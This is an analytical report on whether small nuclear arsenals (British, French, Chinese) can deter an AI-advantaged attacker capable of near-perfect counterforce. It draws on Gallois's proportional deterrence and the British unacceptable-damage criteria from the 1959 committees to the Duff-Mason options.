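# Minimum and proportional nuclear deterrence against a near-perfect first strike

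## Small nuclear arsenals and the first strike that could remove them

Nuclear deterrence tries to prevent an attack by threatening a nuclear response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and Russia and the United States own about 83 per cent of the warheads available for military use. No other nuclear-armed state currently sees a need for more than a few hundred, according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a running count from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

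Britain, France and, for decades, China based their nuclear doctrines on the idea that a small force can deter a far stronger state, provided that some of its weapons would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate. Under this policy, called minimum deterrence, a government keeps only the force it needs to threaten unacceptable damage, meaning a level of loss that it believes its opponent would not risk. It does not try to match the opponent's numbers. *The United Kingdom’s Nuclear Inventory* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2025) describes the British force as a "minimal deterrent". Analysts disagree about whether China still follows the policy, because its arsenal has more than doubled since 2019 (Zhang, *China’s Nuclear Buildup*, 2026).

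A first strike is the opening nuclear attack in a war, and a second strike is retaliation with the weapons that survive it. Counterforce attacks target an enemy's nuclear weapons and the systems that control them, to prevent or reduce retaliation. Countervalue attacks target what the enemy values, such as cities, industry and government. A first strike meant to disarm is counterforce. A small state's second strike is more likely to be countervalue, because a dozen surviving warheads could destroy several cities but could barely reduce an arsenal of thousands.

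All of this assumes that the attacker cannot find and destroy every weapon. A large lead in artificial intelligence might undermine that assumption by helping one state locate hidden weapons and build the missiles and interceptors needed to destroy them.

### Five arsenals and where they are

The most detailed public counts come from a small group of researchers at FAS, two of whom also write the annual chapter on nuclear forces for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The FAS and SIPRI totals match, but they are largely the same people's work and so do not confirm each other. Both are estimates. China has never disclosed the size of its arsenal, Britain stopped publishing operational figures in 2021, and France announced in early 2026 that it would stop too. For January 2026, Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, give these figures:

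| State | Usable stockpile | Of which deployed | Total, with retired warheads | Basing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 5,420 | Land missiles, submarines, aircraft |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 5,042 | Land missiles, submarines, aircraft |
| China | 620 | about 34 | 620 | Land missiles, submarines, aircraft |
| France | 290 | 280 | 370 | Submarines, aircraft |
| Britain | 225 | 120 | 225 | Submarines |

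"Deployed" here means warheads on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The retired warheads are intact but awaiting dismantlement, so the stockpile column is the relevant one for deterrence.

Britain relies entirely on four nuclear-powered submarines that carry nuclear ballistic missiles. One is in overhaul at any time, and the other three have 48 Trident missiles between them, which Britain draws from a pool it shares with the US Navy. Each missile can carry up to eight 100-kiloton warheads, each several times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Britain also plans to buy 12 American F-35A aircraft for a NATO nuclear role from the early 2030s. Under NATO's sharing arrangement, the United States supplies and keeps custody of the bombs, so the aircraft would add nothing to the force that Britain could use alone.

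France also has four missile submarines, one of them in overhaul. Kristensen and Korda assign 240 warheads to the submarines' missiles, or about 80 for each boat in service. Another 50 warheads arm cruise missiles for Rafale fighter aircraft, 40 for squadrons on land and 10 for the navy's single aircraft carrier. President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in the total in March 2026, as Flatoff reported in *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation* (2026).

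China's force is the most mixed of the three. Land-based missiles account for 509 of its 620 warheads, six submarines for 72 and bombers for 20. The remaining 19 or so are for missiles not yet in service. Some of the land-based missiles are in fixed silos and others are carried on trucks. Unlike Britain and France, China keeps nearly all of its warheads in storage in peacetime, separate from their launchers, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The table's figure of 34 is a guess based partly on what US officials have told the researchers about submarine patrols.

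### Why survival counts for more than numbers

Suppose an enemy attacks Britain without warning while one armed submarine is on patrol, and destroys the boats in port and every warhead in store. Britain would have about 40 warheads left, the load that Kristensen and Korda estimate for the submarine at sea. It would have no more than that even if it had doubled the number of warheads in its depots beforehand. If it had instead sent a second armed submarine to sea, it would have about 80 left from the same stockpile.

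The number of boats at sea varies. In late October 2026, three of the four were reportedly out at once, at least one of them on deterrent patrol, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Deploys Three Royal Navy Vanguard-Class Submarines* (2026), though nobody had confirmed what the others were doing. But Britain promises only that at least one will always be on patrol, and an attacker who can choose when to strike will choose a day when few boats are at sea.

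Extra warheads can add very little work for the attacker when they share a missile. China's twelve DF-5B missiles carry up to five warheads each, 60 in all, but an attacker has only twelve silos to hit. The 104 warheads on China's truck-mounted DF-31A and DF-31AG missiles travel on 104 separate launchers, each of which the attacker must find. Dispersal could also protect France's nuclear-capable fighters without any new warheads. Macron's plan allows France to send them temporarily to allied countries, and the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, 2026) points out that they would be harder to destroy when spread over a wider area.

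However, a warhead that survives the first strike may still be useless, because retaliation requires five events in sequence, all of which must succeed.

1. **The weapon survives.** A submarine survives by hiding and a truck-mounted missile by moving. A silo cannot do either. It depends on its concrete, or on its owner firing before the incoming warheads land, a practice known as launch on warning.
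2. **The order arrives.** Someone with the authority to order retaliation must be alive, must know what has happened and must be able to reach the crew. In China's case the crew may also need to receive the warhead and fit it to the missile.
3. **The crew fires.** This takes working equipment and people willing to use it. The government, too, has to want retaliation at a moment when the enemy may still be holding back from its cities.
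4. **The missile penetrates defences.** Interceptors that hundreds of warheads would swamp might stop most of a handful.
5. **The weapon explodes on its target.** The missile, guidance and warhead must all work, possibly after years without a full test.

Kristensen and Korda note that Britain has not completed a successful Trident test launch in more than a decade, and that its most recent attempt, in 2024, failed. Test equipment strapped to the missile's first stage caused that failure. A missile fired in war would not carry this equipment, and the US Navy flies the same missile. Britain's record is therefore weak evidence that its missiles would fail, but it gives a potential attacker less reason to believe they would work than Britain would like.

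A warhead reaches its target only if all five links hold. If each held four times out of five, about one warhead in three would get through, or 13 of the 40 on the British submarine. This calculation wrongly assumes that the warheads on a submarine survive or fail independently. If the attacker finds and sinks the boat before it fires, all 40 are lost. Britain is therefore likely to have either about 40 surviving warheads or none, so an average would be misleading.

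An attacker can work against every part of a deterrent at once, and gains against one part can make up for shortfalls against another. According to Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, the attacker must defeat launch on warning, find and destroy submarines and mobile launchers, destroy the silos, and stop any missiles that get away. It must also overcome its own reluctance to use nuclear weapons, since in the past the fallout from even a flawless attack would have been expected to kill tens of millions. Pimpale also points out that the better an attacker's interceptors are, the less thorough its first strike has to be, which matters especially for small arsenals. Against Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads, a strike that missed one in twenty would leave some 90 for the interceptors. Britain's 120 warheads are not scattered singly, but if they were, the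 same miss rate would leave six.

Pimpale's list includes less about orders and crews. He discusses ways to confuse or delay a defender's warning systems, but a state could also lose its ability to retaliate if, for instance, its leaders died and no valid order went out. For a force as small as Britain's, with perhaps one crew in a position to fire, the people and organisation needed to launch deserve as much attention as the search for the submarine.

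### Near-perfect counterforce

Near-perfect counterforce is an attacker's ability to destroy or intercept nearly all of an opponent's nuclear weapons, leaving a small and uncertain remainder. No state is known to have it against Britain, France or China. Pimpale, who thinks AI could eventually provide it, describes a truly successful counterforce strike today as "nearly impossible". Attackers do not know where all the launchers and submarines are, and they lack missiles fast and precise enough to destroy silos before the missiles inside can be launched. He thinks these problems are more about expense than physics, and argues that AI-assisted research and manufacturing could make solutions affordable by the mid-2030s. This forecast about industrial costs could be wrong about the date or the whole idea, but it is specific enough to be worth working through.

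A perfect first strike would leave nothing to retaliate with, so a minimum deterrent would deter only to the extent that the attacker doubted its own success. A near-perfect strike would still allow some retaliation. If an attacker destroyed or shot down 98 per cent of China's 620 warheads, about twelve would get through. The attacker would not know this number beforehand. It might plan for twelve and face none, or discover that an undetected submarine had raised the number several times over.

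All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals. Kristensen and Korda say that perhaps the most important reason is the wish for a secure second strike as adversaries' weapons and defences improve. Counterforce strikes can also be made with conventional weapons. In May 2025 India used them against Pakistani air and missile bases that the two researchers believe have nuclear missions, though both countries took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional. The Indian strikes came nowhere near disarming Pakistan, but they show that one nuclear-armed state will sometimes attack such bases in another.

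### Who the attacker could be

In this report, an AI-advantaged attacker is a nuclear-armed state whose lead in AI gives it much better detection, weapons design and military production than its opponent. The most likely candidates are the United States and China, with Russia trailing both in AI. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes China as a global leader in AI alongside the United States.

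Britain and France, the countries with the longest experience of minimum deterrence, have mainly planned against Russia. Their governments agreed in July 2025 that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, and Kristensen and Korda describe the aim as a united front against "adversaries like Russia". When Macron revised French doctrine in March 2026, AFP's *France to increase nuclear warheads, work with allies to protect Europe* (2026) placed the speech in the context of Russia's war in Ukraine. Russia has the warheads for a massive first strike but not the AI lead, so it would have to catch up, or obtain the technology from China, before it fitted the description.

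The United States leads Britain and France in AI, but it is their ally and Britain's missile supplier. China could in principle threaten either of them, though neither has built its force around that possibility. An American strike on China fits the scenario best, because the United States has a much larger arsenal and China's has historically been small. Even there, the AI gap may be too narrow. An attacker needs a wide AI lead over the state it means to disarm, and being second in the world might be enough for China to protect itself.

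A country that leads in AI models also still has to turn that lead into better ways of hunting submarines. Perry World House argues that armed forces usually gain an advantage by building a new technology into their training, doctrine and routines rather than by inventing it, and that they do this slowly. The Arms Control Association, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), describes the militaries of the three largest nuclear powers, the United States, China and Russia, as racing to bring AI into both their conventional forces and their nuclear command systems. Their progress is mostly secret, so a small nuclear power has to guess how far ahead they are.

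An attacker would also be uncertain how its target's allies would respond, particularly in Europe. Hoell (2026), in *Second Centers of Nuclear Decisionmaking*, explains that if an enemy eliminated one ally's nuclear forces, another ally could still retaliate with its own. An enemy that sank every British submarine, for example, would have to consider whether France would retaliate. That possibility adds to deterrence only if the enemy thinks France might accept its own destruction on Britain's behalf.

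Two questions follow for Britain, France and China. The first is how many warheads an attacker must expect to survive before it is deterred, which will depend partly on the stake, meaning what it expects to gain by attacking or defeating the smaller state. The second is whether a small arsenal loses all its deterrent value once the likely survivors fall below some number, or loses it gradually, so that it might still prevent some attacks when it could no longer prevent all of them.

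## Gallois's theory of proportional deterrence

The retaliation needed to deter an attacker depends on what the attacker hopes to win. The French air force general Pierre-Marie Gallois based a theory on this link in *Stratégie de l'âge nucléaire* (1960), arguing that a reprisal must cause enough destruction to at least cancel the benefit the attacker expected. A superpower would gain only a limited amount by attacking most countries, so a limited force might be enough to protect them. French strategists called this deterrence of the strong by the weak, and the theory became known as proportional deterrence.

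Gallois also made the case in two articles for the journal *Res Publica*. In *Apologie de l'armement nucléaire*, Gallois (1960) argued that a single Danish missile submarine in the North Sea, able to destroy half a dozen large cities, could deter even the strongest attacker, because the shores of Jutland are not worth losing that many cities. In *Conséquences stratégiques et politiques de l'existence d'armes de destruction massive*, Gallois (1962) used Switzerland as the example and set out the reasoning more fully.

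### The equalising power of the atom

The theory starts from how much destruction a single weapon can cause. Gallois pointed out that the Royal Air Force flew 21,000 bomber sorties to destroy Cologne, while one aircraft destroyed Hiroshima. Before 1945, an army of a hundred divisions would probably beat an army of fifty, but a state with a hundred thermonuclear missiles could not be confident of gaining anything by attacking a state with fifty, since those fifty could devastate it. French writers called this the equalising power of the atom. President Charles de Gaulle argued similarly in 1964 that because a man or a country can die only once, the ratio between two nuclear forces has no absolute value.

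This equality depends on the weaker side's weapons surviving and getting through. Gallois estimated that an attacker would have to launch between 10 and 20 missiles to have a 90 per cent chance of destroying one missile in a concrete silo. Disarming the 800 Minuteman missiles that the United States was then planning would therefore take 8,000 to 16,000. Against submarines, the number approached infinity, at least in theory, because the attacker would have to saturate whole oceans. Retaliation was much easier, since one or two big warheads could destroy a large city without needing to be accurate.

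The silo estimate is out of date. It implies that each incoming missile had only about an 11 to 21 per cent chance of destroying its target, largely because missiles were inaccurate and the attacker's maps could be wrong by several hundred metres. If each warhead had an 80 per cent chance, two would have a 96 per cent chance of destroying the silo. One missile can also now carry several warheads and attack several silos. A small state that follows Gallois's advice today has to rely much more on hiding its weapons than on burying them.

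Gallois's argument about defences holds only for a state that can launch enough extra weapons to make up for those intercepted. German defences shot down about 5 per cent of the British bombers in an average raid, which was enough to wear down the attacking force over several years. He argued that a defence ten times as good would still stop only half of a nuclear salvo, so an enemy that needed 50 missiles to ruin a country the size of Germany would launch 100. A small state whose one submarine on patrol carries 40 warheads cannot launch 80 to make up for better interceptors.

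### When an attack does not pay

Written as an inequality, the rule is that an attack does not pay when

p × D > S

S is the stake, p is the probability that at least one retaliatory weapon gets through, and D is the average damage the attacker would suffer in that case. All three are the attacker's estimates. Gallois accepted that a small state that fired at twenty of a great power's cities might lose 80 or 90 per cent of its own substance, while the great power lost 10 or 20 per cent. He thought this imbalance irrelevant to deterrence. The attacker has to decide whether the territory is worth 10 or 20 per cent of its strength, and the small state's greater losses do not reduce its own.

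Suppose a small state has one submarine at sea with six missiles, each able to destroy one city. The attacker values its prize as highly as two of its own cities. If the attacker has no defences and believes the submarine has an 80 per cent chance of firing successfully, its expected loss is 0.8 × 6, or 4.8 cities, which is more than the prize is worth to it. The table shows how this changes if the attacker gets better at hunting submarines, or builds interceptors that each have a 90 per cent chance of stopping a missile, independently of one another.

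| Attacker's capability | p | D (cities) | p × D | Does an attack worth two cities pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No counterforce or interceptors | 0.80 | 6 | 4.8 | No |
| 60% chance of sinking the submarine before it fires | 0.32 | 6 | 1.9 | Yes, just |
| Interceptors that stop 90% of missiles | 0.37 | 1.3 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Both | 0.15 | 1.3 | 0.2 | Yes |

Counterforce lowers p but leaves D at six in this example, because the missiles share a submarine. If they were on six separate trucks, an attacker that found four of them would reduce D as well. Interception lowers p because often nothing gets through, and it lowers D because when something does, it is usually a single warhead.

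The second row also shows where the inequality is too crude. It treats a 32 per cent chance of losing six cities as equivalent to the certain loss of 1.9, but few governments would start a nuclear war because the expected gain exceeded the expected loss by a tenth of a city. Gallois argued that even a high probability of destroying an enemy's weapons in advance would not be worth relying on, because the results of a misjudgement would be so terrible. On this view, even a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter.

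But he made that argument about powers with large and varied arsenals. He had just described an American civil defence exercise in which an enemy fired 263 warheads of 1 to 10 megatons at the United States, killing more than 50 million people in the initial attack and destroying three-quarters of the country's housing. If retaliation would kill 50 million people, a one-in-fifty chance of it means a million expected deaths. The Danish submarine threatens six cities. For a prize worth two of them, the inequality requires a chance of retaliation above one in three, and for a prize worth a tenth of one city, it requires a chance above one in sixty. A small chance is enough when the damage is very large compared with the stake, which a small force can achieve only if the stake is low. Caution may lower the required probability further, but the inequality can't be used to calculate by how much.

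Gallois acknowledged that the calculation also assumes a certain rationality in governments. He thought this reasonable because governments were becoming familiar with what the weapons would do and the danger was immediate. In the Danish article, he admitted that firing would be a kind of suicide for the small state and that Denmark might prefer servitude, but he answered that no attacker would dare to bet on Denmark making that choice.

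### From proportionate to disproportionate damage

If retaliation would do as much damage as the prize is worth, an attacker breaks even when retaliation is certain and gains on average when it is not. An attacker that puts the chance of retaliation at one in five is deterred only if retaliation would do more than five times as much damage as the prize is worth. A small state must therefore threaten damage greater than the value of the prize, and the excess must grow as its chances of retaliating shrink.

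French strategists came to demand that the damage exceed the stake, not just equal it. The political scientist Raymond Aron had written in 1959 of risks out of proportion to the benefits. In 1960 Gallois asked only that the damage cancel the benefits, but by 1961 he was calling nuclear destruction "incommensurable", and the word became standard in French strategic language. In 1963 General André Beaufre, another leading strategist, held that Moscow's losses would have to be disproportionate to its possible gains. De Gaulle used both versions. He said in 1963 that deterrence was achieved once an adversary saw that aggression was not worthwhile, and in 1964 that deterrence was proportional to the stake, but he also spoke in 1964 of risks incommensurable with the benefit of conquering French soil. France's 1972 White Paper on defence adopted the stronger version, requiring an immediate risk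 out of proportion to the stake of the conflict, although the doctrine was still called proportional deterrence.

"Incommensurable" can mean that the damage is far greater than the stake, or that the two cannot be compared at all. The first meaning adds a safety margin to the inequality, but under the second the inequality no longer applies, because no prize could justify any nuclear loss and the number of surviving warheads would hardly matter. Gallois conflated the two meanings when he wrote that an attacker's losses would exceed its gains and would also have no common measure with the object of the dispute.

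De Gaulle's images were no more exact. He said the aim was to be able to tear an arm off the aggressor, but also that deterrence exists once a country can mortally wound a potential attacker and is fully resolved to do so. A superpower could survive losing an arm, but the threat of that loss deters if the attacker values France less than the arm, which is Gallois's original point. The threat of a mortal wound deters almost regardless of what the attacker stands to gain, but it requires many more warheads.

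Gallois was the best-known advocate of the central ideas behind the French nuclear force, but he did not write French doctrine. He is sometimes credited with designing the force, and *De Gaulle's Force de Dissuasion*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1964, called him its "chief architect". The ideas were older than his book. Admiral Raoul Castex had published the essentials in October 1945, in an article that Gallois called an epiphany. The same reasoning appeared in early British writing on nuclear strategy and in a dossier given to French political leaders in December 1954. General Charles Ailleret, who supervised the first French nuclear test, alluded to it in lectures in 1959. Beaufre and a younger officer, Lucien Poirier, also shaped the doctrine, and de Gaulle decided what became policy.

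In an interview with the American broadcaster WGBH, Gallois recalled spending a night in 1956, from eleven until three in the morning, persuading Prime Minister Guy Mollet that France would need its own nuclear weapons once American cities came within Soviet range. That July he presented his charts to a defence council, which by his account decided to build them. He added that the Suez crisis was a great help.

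French policy also departed from Gallois's recommendations. In 1960 he praised an American proposal to station missiles in Europe under dual control, with both Washington and the host country having to consent before they were fired. He thought Washington could release its half of the control in a crisis, giving the host country sole control. De Gaulle insisted on weapons that France alone controlled. Later French governments planned to use shorter-range nuclear weapons as a final warning before any strike on cities, but Gallois thought such flexibility weakened deterrence.

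### The advantage to a rival that stays out of the war

Gallois thought that his Swiss example made full sense only in a world with two superpowers. If the Soviet Union conquered Switzerland but lost several cities, it would have to rebuild them while the United States, which had stayed out of the war, moved further ahead in their economic competition. He applied the same reasoning to a world of three nuclear great powers, where a war between any two would make the third the victor.

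This became a standard French argument. General Guy Méry, chief of the defence staff, said in 1977 that the damage France could do would put either superpower at such a disadvantage to the other that it could hardly accept the damage. Prime Minister Raymond Barre made the same point that year. British governments also counted on being able to upset the Soviet-American balance in this way.

The argument adds a term to the inequality. If R is what the attacker would lose to its rival after being wounded, an attack does not pay when

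p × (D + R) > S

In the earlier example, a 60 per cent chance of sinking the submarine made the attack just worthwhile. If falling behind a rival would hurt the attacker as much as losing one more city, the expected loss rises from 1.9 to 2.2 cities and the attack is no longer worthwhile, even though the small state has not added a warhead.

Gallois's argument about a rival differs from the one about allies with independent nuclear forces, which Hoell calls second centres of decision-making. Unlike such an ally, Gallois's rival only has to carry on competing, without firing at anyone or running any risk. NATO did not use the idea of second centres explicitly until its 2016 Warsaw summit, where it said that separate British and French decision-making complicates an adversary's calculations.

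A superpower that had lost several cities would probably still have most of its nuclear arsenal, so its rival could not simply exploit the loss by invading. The loss would be mainly economic and political, as Gallois described. The attacker might also be weaker militarily, because it would have used weapons in the first strike. At Gallois's rate of 10 to 20 missiles per silo, disarming a state with 50 silos would use 500 to 1,000 missiles that the attacker might need against its main rival. More accurate weapons have greatly reduced the number required, and the missiles used might matter little to an attacker that could expand production rapidly.

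An AI-advantaged attacker might be so far ahead that no other state could overtake it, even if the attacker lost several cities. The economic part of R would then be close to zero, and the small state would have to rely on the direct damage and any military part of R that remained. Hoell describes the present as an age of several competing nuclear superpowers, with both Russia and China as nuclear peers of the United States. A state able to disarm Britain might still be unable to disarm Russia, which could exploit the attacker's weakness even if Russia were behind in AI. If the attacker could disarm Russia too, it would have no rival left to fear.

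If the United States and China stay closely matched, R could be large. Suppose that China attacked France and lost several cities, perhaps including the places where it designs its chips or trains its AI systems. The United States could pull ahead while China rebuilt. If advances in AI help to produce further advances, even a short delay could be hard to make up, and China would lose much more than the value of the cities. France would benefit whether or not the United States was still its ally.

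An American attack on China would be different because China is the main rival. Disarming it could end the competition, so the stake would be far greater than in an attack on a bystander, and no equally strong AI competitor would be left to benefit from American losses. Russia might benefit, but it starts from much further behind.

Gallois allowed for a case like this. In 1962 he considered the United States the only decisive obstacle to communist domination of the world, and the other Western countries, taken separately, meagre obstacles. An attacker might accept enormous losses to remove the decisive obstacle, so he thought the United States needed "absolute deterrence", the ability to destroy the aggressor's forces and almost all of its territory. Proportional deterrence was for everyone else. By his reasoning, a China that was the last serious competitor of an AI-advantaged United States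 would need a much larger force than the one that might protect France, because its defeat would be worth much more to the attacker.

### Aron's objection and Gallois's reply

Raymond Aron wrote the preface to Gallois's 1960 book and then became one of the best-known critics of its argument. In *Le grand débat* (1963), he introduced French readers to American thinking about nuclear strategy. He found the official French doctrine anachronistic and preferred the flexible response favoured by the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which aimed to meet a limited attack with limited means. He objected that a small national force would be vulnerable to a first strike and would do too little damage with whatever survived, so both p and D in the inequality would be too low.

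He had a good case on vulnerability at the time. France's first nuclear force consisted of 36 Mirage IV bombers, which entered service between 1964 and 1966. Eighteen land-based missiles followed in 1971 and 1972, and the first missile submarine went on alert in 1972. For most of a decade, the French deterrent consisted mainly of aircraft that an attacker might destroy at their bases.

Gallois believed that burying weapons or keeping them moving would be easier for a state than building enough missiles to destroy them would be for its enemy. French strategists later found another use for France's land-based missiles, which stood in silos on the Plateau d'Albion in the south-east. Few people lived there, but destroying the silos would take so many nuclear explosions that the French government could not mistake the attack for a limited one, and it would respond with everything it had left.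 By Gallois's ratio, destroying 18 silos would have required 180 to 360 Soviet missiles. Some called this the "attached goat" theory, after the goat a hunter ties up as bait. France had built the missiles as a stopgap until its submarines were ready, so the theory was a justification after the fact. It also does not address whether enough submarines and bombers would be left to carry out the threat.

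Aron compared the loss of several cities with everything the Soviet Union possessed, which made the loss look small. Gallois compared it with what the Soviet Union stood to gain, and conquering Switzerland would gain it much less than it lost. Gallois's comparison is better when the prize is minor, but Aron's objection is stronger when the stake is high, as it could be for France in a general war for control of Europe.

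Critics also said that a small state facing complete destruction would not dare to use its weapons. Gallois replied that this was true of everyone. The United States expected to lose more than three-quarters of its population if its territory came under attack, yet it still relied on nuclear deterrence. His reply shows that a threat can deter even if carrying it out would be disastrous for the state that makes it. The two threats are still unequal, because Switzerland, unlike the United States, could not threaten to turn the whole Soviet Union into a desert.

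The disagreement was narrower than it can appear. Wodka Gallien, in *Pérennité des forces aériennes stratégiques*, places Aron among those who accepted nuclear forces only if they were American and within the Atlantic alliance. Yet Aron, like Beaufre, also argued that a French force could strengthen Western deterrence by making nuclear escalation more likely if the Soviet Union attacked. He was most doubtful that France could deter a superpower alone.

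Submarines addressed much of Gallois's point about vulnerability, but he knew this could change. He thought better detection might one day make it possible to destroy submarines at sea, and he limited his claim that defences were useless to the years up to 1970. If defences improved, he wrote in a footnote, a small state would need either more weapons or more advanced ones, such as missiles designed to defeat interceptors.

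## How Britain and France set the damage they must be able to inflict

The British and French governments each had to guess how much damage would deter Soviet leaders, then express that guess as a target military planners could use, such as a number of cities, a share of an economy or a number of deaths. British committees lowered their requirement from 40 cities in 1959 to as few as five in 1962, and in 1978 the foreign secretary argued that one million deaths anywhere in the Soviet Union would be enough. French presidents at first demanded more damage than their forces could inflict, and the forces took almost twenty years to catch up.

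*Unacceptable Damage* (Ainslie, 2013) traces the British figures through declassified government files. Ainslie campaigned against nuclear weapons and criticizes the officials involved, but he quotes their documents at length, so readers can check his interpretation.

### From forty cities to five

In the late 1950s JIGSAW, a British military research group, tried to calculate what it would take to make the Soviet Union collapse. It looked at how much destruction Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union had suffered in the Second World War, and which of them had stopped functioning. It concluded that a nation would break down if an attack affected half its population, or three-quarters of the people in its cities. The people affected included many more than those killed. If bombs destroyed between 30 and 50 per cent of a city's buildings, JIGSAW counted everyone who lived there, and many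 people in the surrounding area, as affected.

The method gave very different answers. By one estimate, affecting three-quarters of Soviet city dwellers would take 300 to 500 one-megaton warheads, each about 65 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Affecting half would take 100 to 200. Another JIGSAW calculation came to 17,670.

In 1959 a committee on the future of British nuclear forces looked for a balance between these estimates and a simpler view, common at the time, that no sensible Soviet government would accept the loss of Moscow, or perhaps even Leningrad, to gain any territory. It set the requirement at 40 cities. JIGSAW calculated that this would take 44 one-megaton weapons, with four on Moscow, two on Leningrad and one on each of the others, and would kill 38 million people. The committee's chairman, Sir Robert Scott, thought 40 cities was arbitrary and too high, and proposed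 ten. The air force thought ten was too few, the Treasury wanted a low number because it would be cheaper, and ministers settled on 15.

If the simpler view was right, a force that could reliably destroy Moscow would have been enough, and the ability to destroy the other 14 cities was insurance in case that view was wrong.

The Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for the British government, made a new judgement in 1962, ranking Soviet cities by population, administration, industry, military command posts and telecommunications, and deliberately ignoring psychological and political factors. It concluded that losing 20 major cities would be an unacceptable blow to the Soviet Union. It also thought that Soviet leaders might reasonably regard the certain loss of their five largest cities as an unacceptable disadvantage against the United States. The five-city figure relied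 on the same idea as Gallois's argument about a rival that stays out of the war.

Officials called the five-city figure the Moscow criterion because Moscow was on the list. The term later came to mean a different requirement, that Britain's national force be able to get through Moscow's missile defences and strike the city.

Both 1962 figures suited the Polaris missiles that Britain agreed in December 1962 to buy from the United States for submarines it would build itself. In 1965 the Ministry of Defence expected one submarine to deliver 13 of its 16 missiles, enough for Moscow, Leningrad and five or six other cities. A second submarine would add 13 cities, bringing the total to about 20. In 1969 officials described one submarine as a deterrent "of some significance", with a narrow margin, and thought that two submarines, which could threaten 20 cities, would be more convincing.

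Hermann Bondi, the ministry's chief scientific adviser, suggested in 1971 that much less damage would do. He thought the loss of Riga or Odessa might be enough to deter an attack on Britain alone, but that protecting West Germany as well would require a serious chance of destroying Moscow or a high probability of destroying three lesser cities. Like Gallois, he made the required damage depend on what was at stake. Bondi toughened his text after two colleagues objected. One objection was about how the force would look to an ally: would Bondi want to explain to the French that Britain had designed its force to have "a 50% chance of destroying Riga"? The other was about deterrence. That colleague doubted that losing a couple of western cities would change the Soviet Union's standing against the United States.

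### Moscow's defences and the new requirement

By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was building interceptors around Moscow, and British planners feared that Polaris would soon be unable to get through. A 1972 ministry study made the ability to penetrate these defences its criterion for unacceptable damage. Soviet leaders had presumably defended what they valued most, so a force that could get through would by definition be able to do such damage. Destroying undefended cities might also be enough, but according to the study this would be hard to prove or quantify.

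Michael Quinlan, the defence official who did most to shape British nuclear policy in these years, explained the interceptors differently. The United States could easily overwhelm so few of them, so he thought they must be meant to stop attacks from Britain, France or China. If he was right, their location reflected which attacks the Soviet Union could hope to stop as much as what it valued.

Under the 1972 criterion, the opponent could also raise the requirement by building better defences. The criterion would be almost impossible to meet against an AI-advantaged attacker that could defend most of its large cities, even if the threat of losing one small undefended city would still deter that attacker.

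In 1973 the ministry's scientists estimated a 45 to 88 per cent chance that 12 warheads would get through Moscow's defences, depending on how pessimistic their assumptions were. Britain responded with Chevaline, a costly upgrade to Polaris that used decoys to overwhelm the interceptors, but it did not enter service until 1982. From 1976 Britain could guarantee the required damage to Moscow only when it had two submarines at sea. In March 1976 the chief of the defence staff recommended either firing from the Mediterranean or targeting ten other cities. By June the ministry was proposing that five of the ten would be enough. Quinlan accepted leaving out Moscow only as a temporary measure, but the omission lasted about six years.

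Planners also lowered the damage needed to count a city as destroyed, from severe structural damage to half of its buildings in 1977 to 40 per cent by 1978. They expected such an attack to kill at least 40 per cent of the city's people outright, seriously injure another 15 per cent and lightly injure 15 per cent more. They also considered exploding the warheads on the ground, in case Soviet citizens took shelter. In Leningrad this would halve the area of blast damage, but fallout would expose 55 to 60 per cent of the city to a radiation dose lethal to most people.

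### The Duff-Mason options

In October 1977 the chancellor, Denis Healey, and the foreign secretary, David Owen, questioned whether Britain needed to be able to destroy Moscow. Healey argued that if it did not, Britain should cancel Chevaline. The prime minister, James Callaghan, and his colleagues commissioned a study of the Moscow criterion. A group of officials under Sir Antony Duff turned it into a study of what a replacement for Polaris would need to do, and Ron Mason, by then the ministry's chief scientific adviser, compared the candidate weapons.

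Duff's group considered two definitions of unacceptable damage. Under the first, the destruction had to outweigh what the Soviet Union would gain by removing Britain from the international scene or taking its resources. Under the second, it had to leave the Soviet Union unable, for a considerable period, to compete as a superpower with the United States and China. In terms of Gallois's inequality, the first definition compares the damage with the stake, S, and the second relies on R, the loss to a rival.

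The group's report offered these options. The last column shows how many submarines Britain would need at sea if it armed them with Trident C4, the American missile that Mason's group preferred.

| Option | Targets | Submarines at sea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Soviet command centres, including bunkers, in and around Moscow | 2 |
| 2 | Moscow, Leningrad and two other large cities | 1 |
| 3a | Ten cities, not including Moscow | 1 |
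| 3b | One warhead on each of 30 targets, not including Moscow | 1 |

The group thought that Option 1 was the most likely to deter and Option 3 the least, but that any of them would be adequate. The ministry's policy staff, however, rejected Option 3b as insufficient and suggested that Option 2 would also require two submarines.

The case for Option 1, like the argument about Moscow's defences, was that Soviet leaders seemed to value their own survival and control, as the bunkers they had built for themselves suggested. If they lost control of the country, it would be at the mercy of the United States or even China. But the option needed about twice as many warheads as any other. Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory calculated that it would take 27 or 28 Trident C4 missiles, more than the 16 that each submarine would carry.

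British strikes aimed at Soviet leaders rather than cities would still have killed millions of civilians, according to *Distinction Without a Difference*, a University of Maryland study. The study used the Duff-Mason report, other archives and open sources to compile representative lists of Soviet leadership sites and population centres, then simulated strikes on each. The attack on the leadership would have killed between three and ten million civilians, compared with 13 million for the attack on the population, and would have made large areas uninhabitable for decades. The study reached the same conclusion for the current British arsenal and present-day Russia.

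Ainslie's account helps to explain why the difference is so small. Many of the bunkers were in Moscow and most of the others were within 50 miles of it, and a warhead has to explode on the ground to destroy a bunker, which produces far more fallout. The Maryland researchers also found that officials regarded the civilian deaths as necessary for deterrence, which they think casts doubt on the legality of the strategy. Britain's last detailed official statement on how international law applies to nuclear targeting dates from 1995, according to the Arms Control Association's *How Will the Labour Party Shape UK Nuclear Weapons Policy?*

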